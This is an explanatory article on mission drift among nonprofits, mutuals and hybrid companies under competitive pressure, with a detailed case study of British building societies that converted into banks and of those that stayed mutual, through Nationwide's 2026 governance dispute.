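# Mission drift of nonprofits, mutuals and hybrid companies under competitive pressure

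## What mission drift is and how competition can cause it

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from its founding purpose, whether or not its stated purpose changes. The term applies to organizations that exist to do something other than make money for their owners, such as charity hospitals, savings societies and companies with a social aim in their charter. Many of them sell things and so compete with ordinary companies. A long-standing worry is that competition leads them to price, lend, treat patients or sell much as their profit-seeking rivals do, an outcome called commercial convergence. This concern has applied to British building societies, American nonprofit hospitals and Blue Cross health insurers, and more recently to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders chose unusual legal structures to hold them to a purpose. Scholars disagree about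 how common convergence is and whether competition causes it.

### Nonprofits, mutuals and hybrids

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. The profit goes back into its work. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hansmann, 1980), still the starting point for most writing on the subject, separates donative nonprofits, which get most of their income from gifts, from commercial nonprofits, which get most of theirs from sales. Most nonprofits have both kinds of income. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) gives the Salvation Army as an example of a donative nonprofit that also runs thrift stores, and hospitals as an example of commercial nonprofits that also take gifts. Competitors can do more harm to a nonprofit when more of its income comes from sales.

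A mutual is a firm owned by its customers, with no outside shareholders. Savers and borrowers own a British building society (a mortgage lender), for example, and policyholders own a mutual insurer. Each member of a building society traditionally has one vote, however much money is in their account.

A hybrid organization pursues a social purpose and sells in a market, and is judged on both. The management scholar Julie Battilana includes fair trade retailers and microfinance institutions, which make very small loans to poor people. Hybrids take many legal forms. One American form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, those of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes integrated hybrids from differentiated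 ones. An integrated hybrid serves its social purpose through its sales, as when a lender's customers are the poor people it wants to help. A differentiated hybrid sells to one group to pay for its work with another.

Hansmann argued that people set up firms that have no owners, or can never pay them, because of contract failure, which occurs when a buyer cannot tell whether the seller kept the bargain. A nursing home resident, for example, may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and often an insurer pays the bill. An owner who cut the night staff could keep the savings and might not lose a single customer. In a nonprofit home nobody may keep the savings, so the temptation is weaker, and a family that cannot inspect the care has a reason to choose that home. Donors are in the same position, since someone who pays for famine relief abroad never meets the people it feeds. Hansmann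 granted that a firm without owners might waste money or respond slowly to demand, but he thought that in some trades the gain in trust outweighed these drawbacks.

Hansmann's 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise* explains mutuals by comparing two costs, according to *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001). Dealing with a firm through the market is costly when the firm knows more than the customer or has locked the customer into a long contract. Owning the firm is costly because owners have to watch the managers and agree with one another. The efficient owners are the group for whom the total of the two costs is lowest. Savers in the early nineteenth century had good reason to want to own their banks, since most investor-owned banks speculated with their deposits. A saver who also owns the bank gets back as an owner what the bank takes from him as a customer.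 As mutuals grew, their members became passive and their boards came to choose their own successors. By then, Hansmann thought, many mutuals worked much like nonprofits.

On this theory, a mission-bound firm has an edge over its rivals only while customers need the reassurance. Once they don't, the firm still has its mission, but customers have one less reason to prefer it. After the Great Depression, the US government made deposit insurance compulsory for all banks, and savers had much less reason to care who owned their bank. Hwang and Lund suggest that college rankings have similarly weakened the advantage of nonprofit universities.

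Critics of the theory raise several objections. Ira Ellman, in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), objected that donors and customers have different problems and need separate explanations. Hwang and Lund point to nonprofits and foundation-controlled companies that sell beer, furniture and car parts, which any buyer can judge. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes furthest. It argues that nonprofit managers who cannot take the profits can still benefit from putting in less effort, so both kinds of manager are tempted to skimp on quality, and customers usually cannot tell which ones are honest. Consistent with this, Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, cite a 2001 study by Sloan that found similar quality of care in nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. If the critics are right about quality, competition had less to erode than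 people suppose, and a nonprofit that behaves like its rivals today may always have done so.

### What counts as drift

The Quinoa school in Berlin charges fees to better-off families and takes children from poorer homes free. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, use it to illustrate the risk that such a school might end up with far more children from comfortable homes than its founders intended, though they don't claim this has happened. Mission drift is a lasting shift away from the people the founders meant to serve, so this change would count if it persisted, even if the school's brochures still described the same mission. One lean year with fewer free places would not. If the school raised its fees and rewrote its curriculum but the share of poor children held up, that would be adaptation rather than drift.

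Drift is also different from conversion, which is any legal change from a nonprofit or mutual to an investor-owned company. A mutual's conversion is called demutualization. Conversion may bring drift, but either can happen without the other. In April 2026 Jason Smith, who chairs the Ways and Means Committee of the US House of Representatives, said that large not-for-profit hospital systems look "like hedge funds with hospital beds", according to Brookings' *The governance costs of hospitals without owners*. Smith was alleging drift at organizations that had kept their nonprofit form, though his remark is a political criticism rather than a measurement.

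Closing is different from mission drift. A charity hospital that treats the poor until it goes bankrupt has failed, but it has not drifted. Closures still change an industry. If five hospitals that kept to their missions close and five commercial ones take over their patients, hospital care in the region becomes more commercial even though no hospital drifted.

### Competition and the surplus

The most direct way competition can make mission-bound organizations act commercially is through their finances. Many of them cross-subsidize, using the surplus from profitable work to pay for unprofitable mission work.

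Suppose a hospital earns $100 on each of 1,000 paying patients and uses the $100,000 to treat poor patients free. At $500 each, it can treat 200. If a rival opens and forces prices down by $40, the hospital earns $60,000 and can treat only 120 poor patients, even though nobody there has changed their aims. If prices fall by $100, it can treat none.

Every dollar off the margin costs two free patients, as long as nothing else moves. Plenty of things might:

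| What happens | Money for free care | Free patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall by $40 | $60,000 | 120 |
| Prices fall by $40, and donors give $40,000 a year | $100,000 | 200 |
| Prices fall by $40, but half the paying patients are loyal and keep paying the old price | $80,000 | 160 |
| Prices fall by $40, and the hospital cuts its own costs by $25 per paying patient | $85,000 | 170 |
| The rival is weak, and prices fall by only $10 | $90,000 | 180 |

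The argument therefore depends on a rival strong enough to move prices, customers who will leave over price, no donor to cover the shortfall, and little waste to cut. Where one of these is missing, the financial pressure is weaker and may not arise.

Capps and colleagues discuss a more general 2009 model by Philipson and Posner, in which a nonprofit values its output for its own sake as well as for the profit. If a unit of care costs *c* to produce, and the nonprofit places an extra value *a* on somebody receiving it, the nonprofit would ideally charge *c* − *a*, which is below cost. A rich donor could cover the difference. Without one, the nonprofit has to charge some customers more than cost, and a rival can take those customers away.

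These sums set a ceiling on free care, but a hospital may choose to give less. Capps and colleagues used data on California hospitals from 2001 to 2011 to test whether extra surplus reaches the poor. If cross-subsidy works as in the example, nonprofits should give more when competition weakens. The researchers found no evidence that nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to respond this way, either by providing more charity care or by keeping more unprofitable services open. An earlier study by Garmon, on Texas and Florida from 1999 to 2002, found that hospitals facing more competition provided, if anything, more charity care.

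One possible reason is that higher costs absorb the surplus before it can fund free care. Stensland, Gaumer and Miller (2010), whom Capps and colleagues cite, found that hospitals with less competition and more income from private payers tend to have higher costs. A hospital with no surplus and no donors still cannot keep giving care away, but the evidence suggests that many hospitals give much less free care than they could afford. Moderate competitive pressure might lead such a hospital to cut its costs without reducing its free care.

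### Closure, capital and imitation

The hospital could also refuse to change. If it keeps treating 200 poor patients while earning $60 on each paying patient, it loses $40,000 a year until its reserves run out. Then it shrinks or closes, and firms with no mission to fund take its customers.

Standard theory also predicts this result, because without shareholders to watch the managers, costs should rise until investor-owned rivals win. American hospitals don't fit that prediction well. Only 1,214 of the country's 6,093 hospitals are for-profit, by the figures Hwang and Lund cite. About 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, and *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. Hwang and Lund think a sincere purpose can partly substitute for shareholders by giving managers a direction, motivating staff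 who would otherwise need watching, and giving outsiders a standard to enforce. They admit that this kind of success is hard to measure and that some of their evidence is anecdotal. Survival is also weak evidence that a nonprofit has kept to its mission, since tax exemption helps it survive and drifting might too.

Competition can also create a need for capital. When rivals open branches or buy scanners, an organization that wants to keep up has to find the money. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it must rely on gifts, loans and past surpluses. Hansmann saw a similar handicap for mutual banks, because investor-owned banks could raise equity more easily and so respond better to new technology and to changes in what customers wanted. A hybrid with shares can raise equity too, but its investors then get a say through votes, board seats or their ability to refuse to fund the next round.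 Some founders try to limit this influence by appointing a mission guardian, a person or body with power to overrule investors for the sake of the mission, but the guardian may not use that power when money is short.

Finally, managers copy their competitors. They hire people from rival firms and compare themselves with the same benchmarks, and a bonus scheme that works at a bank starts to look like good practice at a savings society. This can happen even when the organization has a healthy surplus. Wolf and Mair describe organizations that come to favor one of two competing "logics", the assumptions and habits that go with a way of working. Copying is probably the hardest of these mechanisms to prove. Capps and colleagues report that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals generally respond to financial incentives in similar ways. Imitation would produce that pattern, but so would managers responding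 independently to the same incentives.

### Who can walk away

Chris Cornforth, in a 2014 article on mission drift in social enterprises that Wolf and Mair draw on, attributes part of the problem to resource dependence. Every organization needs outside resources, especially money, and whoever supplies what it cannot replace gains influence over it. A charity that gets most of its income from one government contract will tend, over the years, to do what the contract pays for. An organization can try to keep its commercial and social work separate, so that those who pay for one do not steer the other. Wolf and Mair doubt that this works for long, since the two halves tend to lose touch with each other, and an integrated hybrid cannot do it at all.

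Ebrahim and colleagues treat the same difficulty as one of accountability. A hybrid has to answer for both financial and social results, and to several groups that want different things from it. Wolf and Mair, drawing on Ebrahim and colleagues, note that funders and investors can leave when they are unhappy, while beneficiaries often have nowhere else to go and little direct power over decisions. In the hospital example, prices fell because the paying patients could go across town. The 80 poor patients who lost their treatment had no such leverage, and turning them away cost the hospital no income.

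Mission drift takes different forms in differentiated and integrated hybrids, according to Maretich's summary of the research in *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*. A differentiated hybrid drifts when it spends its revenue on growing the business and neglects the work the business was meant to fund. In an integrated hybrid, the warning sign is a product that no longer reaches the intended customers or costs more than they can afford.

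Giving beneficiaries seats on the board is an obvious remedy, but Wolf and Mair report that few social enterprises do so. *Social enterprise accountability* (2018), a study of four Australian enterprises that provide work for disadvantaged people, found that the dominant stakeholders heavily influenced whom each enterprise answered to. Four cases, with interviews of the general managers, can illustrate this influence but are too few to establish a general pattern.

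### Gain for insiders

A different explanation is that mission-bound organizations turn commercial because insiders stand to profit. An old mutual holds reserves that earlier generations of members built up. While the rules forbid sharing out these reserves, nobody is tempted by them. Once the law allows conversion, current members can vote to convert and divide the money. In a mutual with a million members and £500 million in reserves, that is about £500 each. Managers may also gain pay and standing.

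Cook and colleagues consider two explanations for the building society conversions of the 1990s. One is that a more efficient kind of firm replaced an outdated one. They favor the other, in which the main winners were managers and "carpetbaggers", people who put money into a society in the hope of a windfall, while borrowers lost and were worse placed to organize. The Building Societies Association helped to pay for the research, which is a reason for some caution but does not make their account wrong.

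If competition causes mission drift, commercial conduct should appear where margins have fallen, including at organizations whose insiders had nothing to gain. If the cause is insider gain, conversions should cluster where reserves are large and the rules permit a payout, even when business is good. An asset lock is a rule that keeps accumulated assets for the mission even if the organization converts, is sold or closes. It should discourage people who want the reserves, but it doesn't improve thin margins, so a hospital can permanently dedicate its buildings to charity and still have no money for free care.

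Insiders' interests do not always favor a sale. Lewellen and colleagues found that insiders leave after takeovers of nonprofit hospitals, and that nonprofits with poor finances are half as likely as comparable for-profits to be acquired. Insiders' self-interest may well help keep these hospitals nonprofit. Competition and self-interest can also work together, since real competition gives managers a respectable argument for a conversion they would have wanted anyway.

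### What good evidence looks like

Suppose that a nonprofit hospital converts and the number of patients it treats for free falls from 200 to 120, while at similar hospitals that stayed nonprofit it falls from 200 to 150 over the same years. Something common to all the hospitals then probably accounts for 50 of the 80 fewer patients, and conversion for about 30. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would attribute all 80 to conversion.

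*Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025), a study of hospital conversions, found that a for-profit orientation reduces spending on emergency rooms and on patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It also found that nonprofit hospitals near a converting one had more emergency visits and higher emergency spending. Nearby hospitals are therefore a poor comparison group, because if the conversion sent patients to them, the comparison would exaggerate the conversion's effect. Similar hospitals farther away would be a better one.

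Converters are also not a random sample. A hospital may convert because it is losing money, and those losses might have led it to cut free care whatever its legal form. One check is whether future converters were already diverging from other hospitals in the years before conversion. Lewellen and colleagues found no relation between hospitals' nonfinancial performance and acquisition. This eases the concern somewhat, because buyers do not seem to pick out hospitals whose standards had already slipped.

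To learn how competition affects an organization, researchers need more than a good study of conversion. They need a change in competition that the organization did not choose, such as a new law, a merger between rivals or a competitor's arrival. Capps and colleagues came fairly close by following changes in hospitals' market power over eleven years and checking the result with a second analysis based on patients' travel times. Nobody can do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic, because each is a single company with no obvious control group. Any case for or against drift at these companies has to rely on documents, decisions and their timing, so it deserves less confidence.

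## British building societies that became banks, and those that did not

Britain's building societies provide unusually good evidence on mission drift. In 1986 Parliament changed the law for all of them at once. Ten large societies then became banks or sold themselves to banks, while dozens stayed mutual and kept competing in the same market. Researchers can compare a lender before and after it converted, and compare it with others that never did. The comparison is imperfect because the converters chose to convert and were already bigger and more profitable than the rest.

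### How a society worked before 1986

The earliest society, Ketley's of Birmingham, opened in 1775. Members of such societies paid in regularly, built houses together and drew lots for them. Once everyone had a house, the society closed. From 1845 there were also permanent societies, which took money from people who wanted a safe place to save but had no plans to build. Savers wanted higher interest rates than borrowers wanted to pay, but the law limited conflict between the two groups, largely by leaving them little to dispute.

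Cook and colleagues explain that under the Building Societies Act 1962, a society's only business was to raise money from its members and lend it to members against property. A leading legal textbook described this as a "statutory straight-jacket". Since each member had only one vote, nobody could buy control, and few members had much reason to attend meetings. Managers still faced some discipline, because a regulator watched them and unhappy savers could withdraw their money at short notice.

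In theory, the members owned the reserves. To get at them, either three quarters of the members, holding two thirds of the shares, had to sign an instrument of dissolution, or the members had to ask a court to supervise a winding-up. In practice, a society dissolved only when it had failed and a stronger one absorbed it. Each generation of members therefore benefited from the reserves through safer savings and cheaper loans, then left them to the next. The awkward procedure worked as an asset lock, although no law forbade a payout outright. By the mid-1990s, the societies had reportedly built up £16 billion in reserves.

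The old system also faced little competition. Between 1955 and 1980, when societies grew fastest, banks did little mortgage lending and the societies set interest rates together in a cartel. Their good record in those years shows that the mutual form could work in a sheltered market, but does not show that it could survive competition.

### Competition and conversion arrive together

Banks moved into mortgages in the early 1980s, and the societies asked Parliament for wider powers to compete with them. The Building Societies Act 1986 let them offer personal loans and current accounts. It also confirmed their right to borrow from banks and large investors on wholesale markets, up to 20% of their deposits. Ministers and Parliament had raised that limit to 50% by 1997.

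The same Act let a society transfer its whole business to a company. A transfer to a newly created company needed the approval of a majority of the borrowers who voted and three quarters of the investing members who voted, with a turnout of at least 20%. Hardly anyone thought this part of the Act would matter. Cook and colleagues quote a 1987 forecast of a handful of conversions at most.

The drafters had foreseen that people might rush to join a society about to convert. Under one clause, if members received rights to shares "in priority to other subscribers", only those who had belonged for two years could have them. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to all its members, including recent ones, and brought a test case in January 1989. The judge, who called the point "very obscure", decided that a society could favor new members over the general public.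 It would break the rule only if it favored them over other people who were given rights to shares in the transfer document itself. After that, the two-year rule did little to stop new members from receiving a windfall.

Building societies accepted almost any saver as a member. While nobody could take money out of the reserves, open membership took nothing from existing members. Once members could vote to release the reserves, anyone with a small deposit could gain a claim on money that other people had built up over a century.

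### Ten conversions in eleven years

Ten of the fifteen largest societies converted between 1989 and 2000, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them, according to *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies* (Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, 2018). In 1997 alone, five societies left the sector with £194 billion of its £321 billion in assets. The Building Societies Association (BSA), the sector's trade body, keeps a list of what became of each.

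| Society | Left the sector | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989, floated | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | 1995, sold to Lloyds | Became a Lloyds trading name; its branches went to TSB in 2013 |
| National & Provincial | 1996, sold to Abbey National | Stopped trading under its name |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997, floated | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
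| Halifax | 1997, floated | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, which joined Lloyds in January 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997, floated | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | 1997, sold to Bank of Ireland | Its branches and savings business went to the Britannia society in 2005 |
| Northern Rock | 1997, floated | The government nationalized it in February 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | 1999, sold to Halifax | Became a division of Bank of Scotland |
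| Bradford & Bingley | 2000, floated | The government took its mortgages and Santander its savings accounts in September 2008 |

None of the ten converted societies survives as an independent firm. Critics of demutualization often cite this fact, but the societies lost their independence in different ways. Four gave it up on the day they left the sector. Abbey National and Woolwich were bought years before the financial crisis, as listed companies often are. The criticism is more serious for the other four. Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, Alliance & Leicester and Halifax (by then part of HBOS) had all lost their independence or needed a rescuer by early 2009.

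### Windfalls and carpetbaggers

Boards started every conversion except the last, but they still had to win a members' vote. One senior manager at the Halifax said that most of the arguments for conversion would mean little to members, and that "the single argument that will convince them is the release-of-value argument", meaning the money they would receive.

Carpetbaggers, who joined societies in the hope of a conversion payout, opened accounts at one after another, often with the £100 minimum, and some began to campaign for conversion. After one such campaign, 62% of voting members at Bradford & Bingley backed conversion in April 1999, against the board's advice. The result fell short of the legal threshold, but the board took it as an instruction and began the process. Campaigners had talked of payouts averaging £2,000. When the shares floated in December 2000, each member got 250, worth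 £610 at the end of the first day. The payout was disappointing, but it was still a good return on a £100 deposit that the member could also withdraw.

At Bradford & Bingley, 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. Unlike a society, a bank has to pay dividends out of its interest margin, the difference between what it charges borrowers and what it pays savers. The average society's margin was 1.55%, about half a percentage point below that of the large commercial lenders, according to a 1999 survey by the accountants KPMG that Cook and colleagues cite.

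Suppose a family with a £50,000 mortgage receives £1,000 in free shares and then pays half a percentage point more in interest. The extra £250 a year uses up the windfall in four years, with perhaps twenty years of the mortgage still to run. A carpetbagger with £100 on deposit who earns half a point less on his savings loses 50p a year. These figures are invented, and they put the whole half point on the borrower, though savers would bear some of it. But a parliamentary committee similarly estimated in 1999 that the typical mortgage payer was worse off after four years.

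Two independent price surveys in 1998 found that, among Britain's thirty largest lenders, nine of the ten cheapest were building societies and nine of the ten most expensive were banks. The Building Societies Association supplied some of this evidence and had an obvious interest in the result, but the underlying surveys came from outside the sector.

Some communities lost branches as well. Abbey National closed several hundred small sub-branches between 1989 and 1996. BSA-sponsored researchers at Newcastle University found that converted societies were closing branches while mutual ones were opening them. KPMG found that the mutuals had a net loss of just over 1% of their branches, far below the banks' rate, and thought some societies kept branches open to show members what mutuality was for.

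### What the directors gained

Managers could profit from conversion. When Lloyds bought Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary, and he and his family were also due £37,600 in cash bonuses. The law also protected a converted society from hostile takeover for five years. The directors of a mid-sized society such as Northern Rock or Alliance & Leicester may have seen conversion as the best way to avoid being taken over.

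Shiwakoti (2005), in *Building Societies' Demutualization and Managerial Private Interest*, compared chief executives' pay at four of the societies that became banks in 1997 with pay at 15 that stayed mutual. The figures cover 1993 to 2000, are adjusted for inflation, and include estimated values for share options and long-term share awards. Average pay rose from £296,540 to £1,166,250 (293%) at the societies that became banks, and from £172,360 to £284,600 (65%) at the mutuals.

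Shiwakoti found no significant improvement in the converters' return on assets, asset growth or profit growth to justify the pay increase. Chief executives of the mutuals earned more when their societies did better on these measures, but those of the converters did not. Better recruitment does not appear to justify the increase either, because the two converters that changed chief executive around this time promoted directors they already had.

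A few things weaken the case. The converters were about seven times as large as the mutuals, and large firms pay more. Pay at the converters had already risen 61% by 1996, the year before they converted, against 25% at the mutuals, so part of the gap opened before conversion (though directors planning a flotation may have raised their pay in advance). About a quarter of the converters' pay in the last four years came from options and share awards, which a mutual cannot offer. Without them, the increase is 140%. The measure of return on assets also leaves out interest paid, a lender's largest cost, so it is a poor guide to how well directors ran the business.

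In an earlier study, *Conversion, performance and executive compensation in UK building societies*, Shiwakoti, Ashton and Keasey (2004) also concluded that performance did not justify the pay increases, and suggested that the prospect of them may have helped to drive conversion. That caution seems right, because although the studies show that directors gained a great deal, directors could have supported conversion either out of greed or because they sincerely believed in becoming a bank.

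### How the converted societies performed

Defenders of conversion could point to Shiwakoti, Keasey and Hudson (2008), *Comparative Performance of UK Building Societies and Stock Retail Banks*. They studied four large societies that converted in 1997 and together held about 60% of the industry's assets. They found that these four did better than the societies that stayed mutual, and took this as reason to doubt the common view that mutuals outperform banks.

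Batiz-Lazo and Billings (2009), in *Comparative performance of UK mutual building societies and stock retail banks*, accepted the numbers but questioned what they meant. By then all four converters had changed hands, so either the advantage had not lasted or it had never been real. They asked how to define superior performance for a lender, and over how many years to measure it. A lender that takes more risk will usually look better until the risk leads to losses, so four good years after 1997 are weak evidence of how it would perform in 2008.

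Their summary also reports that the four converters outperformed the others in the four years before conversion as well as in the four years after. They were already ahead as mutuals, so conversion cannot be the whole reason for their success. *The effect of building society demutualisation on levels of efficiency* (Webb, Bryce and Watson, 2010) found that converting societies were also more efficient than the big banks. Once these strong societies converted, their results no longer counted as the mutual sector's. This probably helps to explain why an earlier study by Valnek, using data from 1983 to 1993, found that societies earned higher returns on assets than banks, since most of the later converters were still mutual in those years.

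The 2018 study by Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell covers more firms and a longer period. It uses data from 1987 to 2007 to compare all ten converters with seven big banks and ten large societies that stayed mutual. It matches each converter with a mutual and a bank that had a similar return on assets in the year before conversion. The table gives the median for the three years before conversion and for the three years after.

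| | Converters | Mutuals | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding from ordinary savers | 74.8% → 69.0% | 78.9% → 77.0% | 70.5% → 67.8% |
| Lending that went on home mortgages | 93.6% → 91.2% | 95.2% → 97.7% | 20.4% → 22.1% |
| Interest margin | 3.28% → 2.00% | 3.04% → 1.33% | 2.69% → 2.72% |
| Pre-tax profit as a share of equity | 22.4% → 26.0% | 16.1% → 13.6% | 29.6% → 28.5% |
| Equity as a share of assets | 4.9% → 5.0% | 5.5% → 5.3% | 4.2% → 4.7% |

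The building societies that converted became more like banks in their funding. Their reliance on ordinary savers fell by nearly six percentage points, compared with about two at the matched mutuals, so conversion may account for roughly four points of the fall. Their lending remained very different from that of the banks, with mortgages still making up nine tenths of their loans, compared with about a fifth at the banks.

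Margins fell at both the converted societies and the continuing mutuals, so the converters did not start charging customers more than before. Margins fell much further at the mutuals, and the gap widened from about a quarter of a point to two thirds of a point. The banks' margin barely moved. If competition by itself made mutuals price like banks, the remaining mutuals' margins should have moved toward the banks' margin, but they moved away from it. Some of the fall must reflect the high interest rates and housing slump of the early 1990s, which inflated the starting figures, but that applies to the converters as well.

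The converters' ratio of costs to income did not change significantly after conversion, and the researchers concluded that these firms had missed the main goal of demutualization. The regression on profitability is harder to interpret. One coefficient suggests that converters earned better returns after conversion, but others offset it for large firms and for firms with particular kinds of funding. The measure of return again leaves out interest paid.

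Over five years, the converters' median equity fell to 4.45% of assets, below that of the mutuals (5.2%) and the banks (4.7%). The converters now paid dividends out of profits that a mutual would have added to its reserves. With less capital and more borrowing from the markets, they were less able to withstand a bad year.

Northern Rock relied on market funding more than any other converter. Before conversion, the typical converter had lent about £1.14 for every £1 of deposits. By 2006 Northern Rock was lending £3.21, with the markets supplying most of the rest. When those markets seized up in 2007, it could not replace that funding. Savers queued to withdraw their money, and five months later the government nationalised the bank. Just before the crisis, the ratio of loans to deposits averaged 400% across the converters, 126% at the mutuals and 115% at the banks. The 400% average covers few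 firms, because other companies had bought most of the ten converters by then, and Northern Rock's own ratio passed 850% in the year it failed.

The crisis also hurt the mutuals. Casu (2015), in *An Analysis of the Relative Performance of UK Banks and Building Societies*, a report for the BSA, found that profitability fell at both societies and banks in 2008 and 2009. Nationwide, the largest society, took over the troubled Dunfermline in 2009. Two of the ten mutuals in the 2018 comparison also disappeared, Britannia into the Co-operative Bank and Chelsea through a merger with Yorkshire. Societies could therefore disappear without converting, though when one society absorbs another, members still own the assets. Casu found that societies were less risky than banks, based on the volatility of earnings and margins and a standard measure of distance from insolvency.

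### A better form, or a broken one?

Cook and colleagues reject the view that the conversions were an "evolution to efficiency". They argue that the old form was sound until the 1986 Act destabilized it. The Act kept the mutual's large common fund and open membership but gave whoever was a member at the time the power to divide the fund. They describe the result as an unstable hybrid that was bound to collapse eventually.

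The efficiency reading has some support, because building societies faced limits that banks did not. Four of the largest, including the Halifax, said they were converting to get easier access to capital, but they made little use of that access. An analysts' report from 1999 found that the converted societies had been trying to reduce their capital ratios. A society short of capital could also issue certain kinds of debt without converting, as Nationwide did.

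The typical converter did little that the law forbade a mutual to do. Three years after conversion, it still raised about 69% of its funds from ordinary savers and put 91% of its lending into home loans. The legal minimums for a building society at the end of the 1990s were only about 50% and 75%. These categories do not match the legal ones exactly, but the converter was well above both minimums. In the early years at least, conduct seems to have changed more because converters had shareholders to satisfy than because they were free of the legal limits on mutuals. Northern Rock's later growth was an exception, because no building society could lawfully have funded itself as Northern Rock did.

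British conversions happened at large and profitable societies, which fits the insider-gain explanation, whereas American regulators in the 1980s pushed failing savings institutions to convert. The evidence on reserves is mixed. The 1999 analysts' report found that converters had stronger capital than other societies, while the 2018 study found that they had somewhat less equity for their size. The two may have measured capital differently. Converters were so big that their reserves were large in pounds in either case, but these studies don't compare reserves per member, which would better indicate how much a carpetbagger could gain.

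Competition still played an indirect part. If banks had not entered the mortgage market, societies would not have pressed for new powers, and Parliament might not have given them a way to become banks. But the timing of the conversions fits windfalls and managers' ambitions better than it fits financial distress. The societies that converted were more efficient than the banks, and for years afterwards those that stayed mutual offered cheaper mortgages than the converted ones.

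The societies could not have kept cutting margins forever. Narrower margins meant smaller profits, and average capital in the sector fell from 8.4% to 8.29% in KPMG's 1999 survey. In a 1997 study, the investment bank SBC Warburg Dillon Read estimated that four of the largest societies could maintain their pricing indefinitely and the others for between nine and 34 years. The better rates customers received in the late 1990s were therefore partly a gradual distribution of old reserves, which the converters had paid out all at once.

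### Why the conversions stopped

No society has converted since Bradford & Bingley. The most common explanation is the charitable assignment, an agreement new members sign on joining that gives their windfall to charity if the society converts. Nationwide has required it since November 1997, and most of the remaining societies adopted something similar.

The assignment is an unusual asset lock because it binds members individually, as they join. Take again the mutual with a million members and £500 in reserves for each of them. If 300,000 members have joined since the rule came in, £150 million of any payout would go to charity. The other 700,000 would still get their £500 and might still want it. But conversion needs the support of three quarters of the investing members who vote, and 30% of the members now have nothing to gain. If they vote at the same rate as the others and all vote no,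 they can block it. Each year more of the earlier members leave and more new ones sign, so the share with nothing to gain rises and conversion becomes harder.

The rule also had no visible drawback. Nationwide gained more than two million customers in the first three and a half years after adopting it, which suggests that ordinary savers did not mind giving up a windfall they had never expected.

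Societies also used rougher methods. Some suspended the membership of suspected carpetbaggers or ruled their proposals invalid. The Building Societies Act 1997 let societies require more members' signatures before a resolution could reach the annual meeting, and changed the voting thresholds. By the end of the 1990s, a conversion could pass only if half of the investing members took part in the vote. Members voted down conversion at Nationwide and Britannia. In 2001 Nationwide refused to hold a vote.

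The Halifax spent £153 million on going public, and most of the societies left after 2000 were too small for a flotation to make sense. Size explains why small local societies faced little pressure to convert, but it doesn't explain the same lack of pressure at Nationwide, which was always big enough to float. Investors had also become less interested. By 2000 bank shares were falling, and there was speculation that Bradford & Bingley would have to find a buyer instead of floating.

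In 2001 Cook and colleagues thought that the assignments might not hold and that the remaining societies needed a new law to protect them. They were too pessimistic, since the sector has survived for a quarter of a century under an Act they considered fatally flawed, with defenses it mostly built itself. A badly designed law made a rush to convert possible, but boards and members who wanted to stay mutual could still stop one. The sector has not recovered what it lost to conversions, however. Converting back is practically impossible, and Cook and colleagues could name only one society founded in recent decades, the Ecology Building Society of 1981.

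### Nationwide and the sector in 2026

Building societies held around £150 billion in assets in 2000 and over £600 billion in 2024, according to a BSA report (2026). Inflation accounts for part of the growth. The report also found that societies still hold more equity for their size than banks do, and that their earnings are lower and steadier. By 2017 societies held about 18% of Britain's retail deposits and 22% of its outstanding mortgages. By 2014 the five largest societies, led by Nationwide, held more than 80% of the sector's assets.

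The legal limits remain, though they are looser than in 1962. According to the 2018 study, a society must keep at least 75% of its assets in loans secured on homes and raise at least half of its funds from individual members. A 2007 Act allowed the Treasury to let societies raise up to 75% of their funds from wholesale markets, but the Treasury had not used this power by the time of the study. If it had done so before the crisis, societies could have come closer to Northern Rock's reliance on wholesale funding without converting into banks.

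Mutuals have also found ways to raise money from investors. In August 2026 Nationwide resold £100 million of its existing core capital deferred shares, according to its *Results RNS*. Investors bought them for the periodic returns that Nationwide may pay. The sale did not increase the number of shares in issue, but a market for such shares weakens the old argument that a large mutual must convert to raise outside capital. It also means that some of the surplus now goes to people who hold the shares as an investment.

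By then Nationwide had also bought a bank, Virgin Money. The government had broken up Northern Rock and sold the healthy part to Virgin Money in a deal that closed on January 1, 2012, so a small part of what left the mutual sector in 1997 has now returned to it. ShareSoc, which campaigns for individual shareholders, calls the acquisition Nationwide's largest strategic decision ever in *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) and objects that Nationwide's members had no vote on it.

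That complaint fed into a dispute over who controls the society. In July 2026 James Sherwin-Smith, a member, stood for the board without its support, in Nationwide's first contested election since 2005. Nationwide's ballot has a "Quick Vote" box at the top, which lets members follow the board's advice on every question with one tick. In 2025, 87% of voters used it. The board opposed Sherwin-Smith, so each Quick Vote counted as a vote against him. He told City AM, in *Nationwide accused of picking 'unfair fight' with member board candidate*, that the arrangement set a dangerous precedent. Nationwide declined to suspend Quick Vote.

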